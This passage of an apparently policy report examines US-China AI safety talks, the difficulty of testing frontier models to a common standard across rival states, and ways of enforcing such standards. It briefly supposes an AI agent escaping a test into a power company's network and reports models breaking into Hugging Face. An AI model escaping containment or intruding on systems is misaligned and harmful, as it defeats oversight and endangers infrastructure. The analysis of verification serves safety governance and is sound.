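| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive exchange of views on AI risks | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Protest against US restrictions; the UN as main channel |
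| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence on military AI | Nothing further on AI | Nothing further on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | A protocol against non-state actors (interviews) | An agreement to hold government talks (written) |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" | Xi's offer to prevent misuse and abuse jointly |
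| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared commitment known | "Minimum guardrails"; humans in all military decisions made with AI (oral) | AI "always under human control" |

### What the dialogue is supposed to do

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech on November 10, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China has confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but its September text did not mention testing.

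The exchange on testing is the most relevant of these plans to a frontier standard. Experts who compare methods might find some that both countries could use, though neither country would be obliged to adopt the other's. They would have to choose carefully which tests to compare, because the classified US cyber benchmark and China's test of chatbot content are both poor starting points.

The incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Suppose an AI agent escapes a test at a Chinese company and gets into an American power company's network. Beijing could tell Washington that this was an accident before anyone retaliated, provided the company had told Beijing and Washington believed the message. The warning would have to arrive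 quickly, and the domestic rules are not designed for that. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long, and its reports go to a state office that has no part in the channel.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a hard case. It was serious, and Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS) cites it as a reason for the two governments to keep talking. But it involved private companies, and Washington might have thought it did not concern Beijing.

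The published texts set no common limit on what models may do, give neither government a way to check the other's statements, and do not require either to slow down or withhold a dangerous model. Washington and Beijing have begun with alerts, which require the least of them. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin instead with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system.

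The two governments largely agree in opposing a slowdown in AI development. The Trump administration had flatly rejected companies' calls for one, and in September the Chinese Foreign Ministry also pushed back against those calls and warned against "fear-mongering". Trump's claim that China shared his position was therefore partly true, although Xi was much more willing to talk about safeguards.

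### Expertise without authority

Two and a half years of meetings have produced little. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, puts much of the blame on how the two governments are organised. An effective negotiating team would need people who can evaluate models, judge threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and get decisions from top leaders. In both countries these abilities are spread across agencies, and few people have both the expertise to test models and the authority to make decisions, a problem Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap.

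On the American side, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the most experience with frontier models but cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with China. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations that the president had assigned to him. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his staff is small.

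The Chinese side is divided along similar lines. The Foreign Ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but it cannot assess a model or give orders to the agencies that regulate the technology. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market but mainly judges its content. Researchers at institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory can test for dangerous capabilities but have no authority to negotiate.

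Asia Society predicts that leaders who endorse talks without filling these gaps will get "a channel, not a process". The September outcome largely fits that prediction so far. Bessent and He Lifeng had the authority to agree on a channel, but what it would cover remained undefined.

#### The Geneva channel

Asia Society's main example is the Geneva channel, which it thinks ended mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it. A Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs lists the co-chairs as a Chinese Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America and Oceania, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology and a White House technology director. The envoy's position disappeared with the change of administration, while the government's testing centre continued under a new name. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and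 Schonander, 2026) also recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because of what went wrong in Geneva.

The evidence for Asia Society's argument is weaker than it first appears. China sent its internet regulator and its industry ministry to Geneva, and the US delegation included the Commerce Department, which housed the testing centre. A new president who wanted no part in the talks could have ended talks between engineers too. And six months after Geneva, the two countries reached their understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That success may still support Asia Society's argument, since both states have had institutions for nuclear weapons for decades, with their own experts and a clear chain of command. But it was also an easy promise to make, because neither president is likely to want a machine to make that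 decision.

#### An agency and a network

If the exchange on testing went ahead, CAISI would be the obvious American participant. It has no exact Chinese counterpart, because CnAISDA is a network whose members cannot speak for one another. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

CAISI is also a difficult partner for Beijing because its assessments of Chinese models are sometimes politicised. Asia Society adds that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same conferences.

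This mismatch would slow the work but need not prevent it. Beijing could authorise one or two laboratories from the network to speak for China, and Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push it to do so. Choosing a subject would be harder. Asia Society considers cyber capabilities especially sensitive because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and stealing its technology. It thinks the risk of AI helping with biological or nuclear weapons would be easier to discuss, since neither country wants others to acquire such abilities. But the Americans have built their newest testing process around cyber capabilities, where they can share the least.

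The US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Their experts could discuss general testing methods with Chinese colleagues without revealing the test questions.

### Mistrust and rivalry

The simpler explanation is that neither government wants to give the other an advantage. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and claims only that bureaucratic problems can make the talks fail even when leaders want them to succeed.

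Bessent has spoken openly about the rivalry. In May he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. He also said Washington would use "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. In November he said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

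Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incidents and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into a framework that the United States defined alone. Some Chinese state media and commentators claim that Washington sought the talks because it fears it is losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. Xi takes a friendlier line in public, acknowledging in Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) that the two countries compete in AI but saying they have even more reasons to cooperate.

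American opinion is also divided, though not along party lines, according to Semafor. Some people who want a channel still do not trust China to use it honestly, while others fear that talks could backfire. The suspicion extends to technical questions. Chinese researchers argue that no one can properly assess a model without access to it. This is true of American testers as well, but in Washington the argument can sound like a request for American technology.

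MacCarthy and Schonander would protect the talks by keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. This would be sensible if both governments accepted it, but they have little record of accepting such limits. China protested against American restrictions in Geneva, and Bessent wanted to discuss open-weight models in New York. The new US rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, observed after Geneva that governments cannot entirely separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship.

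Scattered expertise can explain why an exchange on testing is slow to start, but not why there is no shared text on humans in military decisions, which the two leaders could have approved without evaluating any models. The governments also don't need technical expertise to name the officials who will answer the incident channel or to list a few events that those officials must report. They may have settled such details in private, but if they have not, unwillingness is the likelier reason. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where they could publish a list of reportable events.

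## Can rival countries test models to the same standard?

Organisations in rival countries can already get similar results when they run the same public test on a model that anyone can download. Between August and October 2026, three of them measured how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), writes code that exploits known software flaws. Z.ai scored its own model at 54%, Japan's AI safety institute at 52%, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, at about 61%. Agreement is much harder on tests that governments keep secret and on closed models that foreign testers cannot access. Seemingly trivial details can also prevent agreement, as when the Japanese institute's first attempt scored the same model at 4%.

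### Six choices behind a verdict

Testers have to make several choices that can each change the verdict on a model: the harm to test for, the set of tasks, the tools and effort they allow the model, the scoring rule, the risk threshold and the form of the report.

Governments disagree about what counts as harm. In 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese, but China's security assessment rewards some of the same behaviour. Even a shared test that left out political content would have to focus on one specific danger. "Help with biological weapons" is too broad, because one institute might count correct answers to laboratory questions while another might measure "uplift", or how much better people do with the model than without it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is taking public comments on draft guidance for uplift studies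 until February 22, 2027.

The choice of tasks matters because a model may have seen public ones during training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both models scored about 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The two tests measure different skills, so memorised answers may not explain the whole difference, but a tester who used only the public test would have rated the models as equal.

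The Japanese result shows how much tools and settings can matter. The institute used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task is based on a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model writes attack code, and a scoring tool runs it and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, well below its predecessor.

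The institute then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings, mostly to let the model keep its earlier reasoning in view, and ran the test again. The average rose to 8.34 points. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it could not tell which one had raised the average.

| ExploitBench score, as a share of the maximum | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
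|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not run again |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | 38.1% |

A tester who knows a model less well than its developer will tend to underestimate it. CAISI had a milder version of this problem when it tested GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Such errors are dangerous because a low score looks like good news, and a busy institute may not check it. A government can also easily protect a national champion by running the agreed test with poor settings and truthfully reporting the result.

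Scoring rules explain part of the remaining difference on GLM-5.3. CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and counted the best, while the Japanese institute gave it one. Averages can also hide the occasional complete success, which matters to an attacker. When the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That would count as a success if the model were scored on its best attempt, but only as a partial failure if it were scored on the average.

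CAISI's assessments of Chinese models mostly do not address risk thresholds. They report how far a model trails the best American models. This is useful for tracking competition but not for deciding what is safe, because an unchanged model falls further behind when the best American models improve, without becoming any less dangerous.

Whether anyone abroad can find a mistake in a test depends on what the report includes. Japan's institute published its scores with an explanation. If it had published only the 4% score, other governments might have concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor.

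### When two institutes disagree

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each give the same model 40 hacking tasks. Their governments have agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds at 40% or more. The American institute counts 18 successes (45%) and flags the model, while the Chinese institute counts 12 (30%) and clears it. Each side may suspect the other of cheating.

The two institutes should first work out whether chance could explain the 15-point gap between their results. Each ran 40 tasks, and together they counted 30 successes, or 37.5%. If that is the model's true success rate, the standard error of the difference between their results is √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/40 + 1/40)), or about 10.8 percentage points. The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they dismiss chance. Two honest institutes with identical methods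 would see a gap at least this large, six successes or more, about one time in five.

Neither institute has shown which side of the threshold the model is on. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45% for the Chinese result and from about 31% to 60% for the American one, so both include 40%. If the rule were to flag a model unless its whole interval was below 40%, both institutes would flag this one. If the rule were to flag a model only when its whole interval was above 40%, both would clear it. Either rule would end the disagreement, but to choose one, the governments would have to decide whether they would rather hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one.

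Adding tasks would make the comparison more precise, but only slowly. A gap of 15 points would just reach two standard errors if each institute ran about 80 tasks. Each would need about 160 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

Using the same tasks would help more. Suppose both institutes ran the same 40 tasks, and all 12 successes in the Chinese test were among the 18 in the American test. The results would then differ on six tasks, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about one time in 32. The institutes should then suspect a difference in their settings and compare the logs of those six tasks. Here, how they analyse the results matters as much as the results themselves, and NIST has argued in a paper that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use.

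| Part of the evaluation | What a common protocol would have to fix |
|---|---|
| Harm | One named ability, and the kind of user it would help |
| Tasks | The same tasks, or a common recipe with difficulty measured by how long human experts take |
| Tools and effort | Software, prompts, limits on tokens and attempts, whether safeguards are on, and a check that the model is using its tools |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and whether the first, average or best attempt counts |
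| Threshold | The limit, and how much statistical doubt is acceptable on either side of it |
| Report | All runs, including failed set-ups, with enough logs to trace a disagreement |

### Joint tests among allies

The international network of government testing institutes has run three exercises to practise testing models to the same standard, and no Chinese institute took part. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model by the American company Meta, on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the results, as did the techniques the institutes used to run such a large model efficiently.

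Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested models in different languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The participants translated thousands of prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy into ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two open-weight models. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

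The institutes used another AI model to judge the answers and had people check its judgments. They found that the AI judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. This would be a practical difficulty for an American and a Chinese institute, because each would probably test in its own language and use a judge it trusted.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International joint testing exercise*, a page by the UK's AI Security Institute, says the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. The United States, which had helped lead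 the pilot, is not on the UK page's list of participants.

These exercises were a good way to find out where methods differ. But they were easier than a test between rivals would be, because the participants trusted each other, used mostly public material and had no release to approve or block.

### How Western institutes test Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. It can do this without anyone's permission. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

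The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 came closest to a common protocol between two governments. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts on the simulated network, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% but never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The best models did this in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

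The two institutes published their attempt counts, token limits and main caveats, including that the simulated network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route in. But ten attempts is a small number, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

Several organisations have estimated how many months Chinese open-weight models are behind the best American or closed models, and their estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

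| Model | Who estimated it | Abilities measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Mainly reasoning and agent tasks | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
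| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 |

DeepSeek's estimate comes from its own technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's less favorable estimate. The British figures are in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several benchmarks to produce the GLM-5.3 estimate.

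CAISI and UK AISI agreed on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which is the most encouraging result in the table. CAISI used two public benchmarks and UK AISI used 70 tasks of its own, but both found the model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Two institutes can evidently get the same answer without sharing their tasks, at least when both are competent and neither wants a particular result.

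### The quarrel over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 set off a sharper argument, mainly about safeguards. When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that the model lacked meaningful safeguards and that attackers could easily bypass the ones it had. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models.

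Other testers support at least the finding on capability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

Z.ai could object to the way Western institutes compare safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a downloaded model with nothing added, while the American models in its safeguard tests had the filters that their developers run on their own servers. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. Testing the downloaded model is still reasonable, because anyone can run it without filters. A common protocol could require tests of both the downloaded model and the developer's service. CAISI also disputes some of Z.ai's claims.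 Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

Chinese readers have a broader reason to distrust these assessments. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, gives the centre the job of assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The centre's numbers closely match Japan's and Z.ai's own figures, which suggests they are accurate. But a Chinese official would find it hard to accept findings from a centre with that mandate.

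### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations have published much less about American models. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes how Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 compared its scores with those of American competitors. On CyberGym, a test of finding and verifying software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

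A one-point difference on CyberGym means little, and Z.ai chose the comparison. Z.ai also presumably copied the Mythos 5 score from Anthropic, since only a small group of Anthropic's partners could use that model.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested American and Chinese models against the yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines of its risk framework. It reported that no model crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. An American institute could usefully try to reproduce this result, because the laboratory tested models from both countries with the same method and stated its thresholds.

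Access is the main obstacle to more such work. American testers can download China's best models, but the best American models are closed, and Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models. American developers give CAISI versions of their models without the outer safeguards, but no Chinese institute gets these. The imbalance may shrink if Chinese models also become harder to obtain. Participants at the July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that Chinese companies were becoming less open under commercial pressure and had begun to release models in stages.

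### Tests too dangerous to share

A good test of whether an AI model has dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge. In a test about biological weapons, the questions show which steps experts consider difficult, and the marking scheme shows how to get past them. A government that gave such a test to a rival would have to trust the rival's laboratories, security and intentions.

Cyber tests are easier to share if they use flaws that software makers have already fixed. ExploitBench can be public because the 41 flaws it uses have all been fixed. A test based on unfixed flaws would measure the danger better, but anyone who had it could use those flaws in real attacks. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, so a dangerous biological test question stays dangerous. Asia Society expects Washington and Beijing to find biological risks easier to discuss than cyber risks, but they may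 find biological tests much harder to compare.

Keeping test tasks secret also stops developers from training a model to pass them. But whoever operates the server can read the tasks, so they stay secret only while the model runs on a trusted computer. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

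The United States cannot compare its classified cyber benchmark with a Chinese test without revealing the benchmark. CAISI's work is easier to exchange because its job is to lead unclassified evaluations. But Tanner and colleagues point out that nobody has explained whether the new federal framework will use CAISI's tests or run separately.

### Shared methods, a neutral site or results only

Countries could agree on a method while each keeps its own tasks private. UK AISI already sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to more than ten years in security. A Chinese institute could write tasks for the same levels of experience without seeing the British tasks.

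Both institutes could run the two sets of tasks on the same downloadable models to check that the sets are equally hard. They could convert scores between the sets using CAISI's method for combining benchmarks, which comes from the design of school exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A model that scores 400 points higher in ability has ten times the odds of succeeding at the same task.

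Suppose GLM-5.3 solves 50% of the American tasks and 91% of the Chinese ones. Its odds of solving a task are about 1 to 1 on the American test and 10 to 1 on the Chinese one. If the tasks within each set are equally hard, the Chinese tasks are about 400 points easier, and a threshold of 40% on the American test would correspond to about 87% on the Chinese one. The institutes would need several reference models to do this well, because a single model may happen to be good at one country's tasks.

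Such a conversion compares how difficult tasks are. It does not show whether the tasks test for the right danger, whether an institute ran them properly on a new closed model, or whether the institute kept them from its own country's developers.

A neutral test site would deal with some of these doubts. Each government would bring its tasks to a sealed computer in a third country, the developer would bring its model, and inspectors from both sides would watch the run and leave with only the scores. Singapore would be a plausible host because it helped lead the network's first two exercises. Abu Dhabi has the computing power, but its data centres depend on American goodwill, which would worry Beijing.

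Software may eventually make a physical testing site less important. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data or models without handing over copies. Even at a perfect site, a developer could submit a weaker version of its model than the one it uses or sells. The developer would also have to let model files worth billions of dollars leave its buildings, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to send them to a site where Chinese inspectors worked.

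Exchanging only results would be the easiest to arrange. Each government would test its own developers' models in secret and tell the other whether any had crossed an agreed threshold. This would reveal almost nothing about the tests, so each government would have to take nearly everything about the other's on trust, from the tasks to the effort put into them. A result can be wrong even if nobody is dishonest, as Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was. A report of "below the threshold" would be more useful if it included the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit, the state of the safeguards and the confidence interval, none of which would reveal the test questions.

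All three arrangements work best for models that anyone can download, because the other side can repeat at least the public part of the test. For closed American models, the Chinese government would depend on what the US government and the developers chose to disclose.

### Chinese and UN efforts on evaluation

China has offered shared testing methods of its own. In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) invited others to share benchmarks under a project called the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. CAICT's close ties to China's AI Industry Alliance could help it bring in developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

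Other Chinese-led work supports the idea. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Their survey of 24 countries found that most had relevant institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. This suggests that many governments would welcome tests they could borrow. No joint test under CAICT's initiative is known so far. Western institutes may hesitate to give benchmarks to a Chinese government body, but that is no reason to withhold those that are already public.

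At the same Geneva summit, a workshop on July 8 built on the benchmarking work of the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) Study Group 21, in which both American and Chinese organisations can take part. Under the ITU's rules, a purely technical document on how to describe and report a benchmark would pass much more easily than one with risk thresholds. Some participants in the July meeting expected the United States and China to split over standards for AI agents, which most of the newer cyber tests measure.

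Either group could realistically start by producing a common report form. GLM-5.3 would be a good model to try it on, because its weights are public and because a Chinese developer, a Japanese institute and an American institute have already published scores to compare.

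## What would hold rival states and companies to a common standard?

A common report form would make test results easier to compare, but it would not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. Whether an agreement needs inspections and penalties depends on why the parties might break it. If the United States and China only disagree about whose standard to use, they need neither. If the standard delays the release of a valuable model, each side has a reason to cheat, and the agreement will last only if the other side is likely to notice the cheating and able to respond.

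### Whose standard to use

Suppose the United States and China both want a single format for test reports, but each prefers the one its own engineers already use. Each cell in the table shows the benefit to the United States first and to China second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China uses the US format | China uses the Chinese format |
|---|---|---|
| US uses the US format | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
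| US uses the Chinese format | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The two governments may argue for years about which format to adopt. But once both use the same one, a country that switched alone would be worse off, so nobody has to enforce the standard. Many ISO standards work this way, including those for the dimensions of shipping containers. Standards for frontier AI terminology and report forms probably would too.

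### When compliance delays a release

A rule that holds back a model until it passes a safety test is different, because a developer that ignores the rule can reach customers first. The payoffs might then look like this, whether the players are two governments or two companies:

| | China complies | China breaks the standard |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US breaks the standard | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

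The United States and China each gain 1 by breaking the standard, whatever the other does. So both break it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation becomes possible if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly, for example with each new generation of models. Suppose each side detects a breach by the other with probability p in each round, detection ends cooperation for good, and there are no false alarms. The discount factor d is the weight each side gives to the next round compared with the present one.

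1. A country that breaks the standard once gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1.
2. If the other side detects the breach, the country gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Measured from today, these losses add up to d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d/(1 − d).
3. The breach has a probability p of detection, so its expected cost is p × d/(1 − d).
4. Compliance pays if this cost is at least as large as the gain of 1, which means that p must be at least (1 − d)/d.

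If d is 0.8, p must be at least 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so inspectors would need to catch only one breach in four. A country that cheats undetected faces the same calculation in the next round, so repeated cheating doesn't benefit it either. If d is 0.5, inspectors must catch every breach, and if d is lower, no inspection system is good enough.

The weight d reflects doubts about the agreement's survival as well as impatience. Suppose each side thinks the agreement has a one-in-four chance of collapsing each round for unrelated reasons, such as a change of president. A d of 0.8 then falls to 0.6, and the necessary detection rate rises from 25% to 67%. The 2024 Geneva talks lapsed after a change of president.

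### What the model leaves out

In the model, breaking the standard brings only a modest gain. With d at 0.8, the expected loss from a breach cannot exceed 4. If a government believes that secretly training one AI system could bring a decisive lead worth 5, even the certainty of being caught will not deter it. Such a lead might also leave the other side unable to retaliate.

A third country outside the agreement can undermine it. Suppose its developers take customers from developers that comply, reducing the payoff from mutual compliance from 3 to 2.5. A breach would then gain 1.5, and losing the agreement would lower the payoff by only 0.5 per round. The detection rate needed to deter a breach would triple to 75%.

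False alarms are also likely, since competent institutes can get different results from the same model. If a single alarm ended the agreement, a false alarm rate of 5% per round would end it after 20 rounds on average, even if every party complied.

The model also treats each country as a single player. In practice, a government may want to comply while one of its companies cheats, or it may prefer not to investigate. Enforcement therefore has to apply to both companies and the governments that supervise them.

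### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for holding both states and companies to a common standard. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, checking whether each country had put the standard into law and could enforce it. Each country's own regulator would deal with the companies.

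As one possible standard, they suggest three kinds of domestic licence: one for developers for each model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one for AI companies above a computing threshold, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The model threshold is a hundredth of California's and would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and the Emirati Falcon 180B.

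Trade restrictions would enforce the standard. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and would refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must adopt these restrictions to get its own certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a violation because they would lose trade, and each hopes that another will act. Under this rule, punishment happens by default, and a government that wants to avoid it must persuade the others.

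Some evidence supports the use of trade. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that trade and finance agreements were the main exceptions.

The plan also protects company secrets fairly well, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter OpenAI or Alibaba. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly. This would suit Saudi Arabia or the UAE, where data centres are growing faster than the capacity to regulate them.

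Neither the United States nor China would qualify today, because neither licenses frontier models on safety grounds. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can see where a machine was made but not whether its designer used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could unravel if a few key markets left. The United States and China would both be key markets, so either could threaten to leave if the organization ruled against it.

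### Blacklists, bank rules and aviation audits

The proposal borrows from systems that already hold governments to common rules. Those systems all depend on someone withholding something the offender needs, so the proposal has to specify what could be withheld from a state or company that breaks an AI standard.

#### Money laundering

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Member governments review one another's laws and check whether they work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list while they carry out an agreed plan, and the worst cases on a "black" list. Banks then examine customers from those countries more closely or avoid them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by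 an average of 7.6% of GDP.

The UAE was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and tightened its supervision to get removed. A Gulf government that relies on foreign investors and suppliers is evidently sensitive to this kind of pressure. In AI, cloud companies and chip sellers could take the banks' place by turning away customers in listed countries.

Blacklisting is much less promising against a great power. In 2016 the United States got FATF's lowest rating on the transparency of company ownership, but it never appeared on FATF's blacklist or grey list. This was within the rules, because listing depends on a country's overall results. But even if the United States had been listed, banks could hardly have shunned the country that issues the dollar. FATF also decides by consensus, and both the United States and China are members.

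#### Bank capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1974, has no legal power over any bank, but its members write its standards into their own rules. Under Basel III, which followed the financial crisis of 2008, a bank's core capital must equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends, and one that falls below the minimum can lose its licence.

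Brookings named the Basel banking rules and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, as models for an enforceable AI standard. Basel appeals to rivals because each country punishes only its own companies. An AI version could also copy Basel's capital buffer, which limits dividends and bonuses at a bank that falls slightly short but lets it keep operating. A developer whose safeguards fell slightly short might have to limit a model to vetted customers, and only a serious failure would stop the release.

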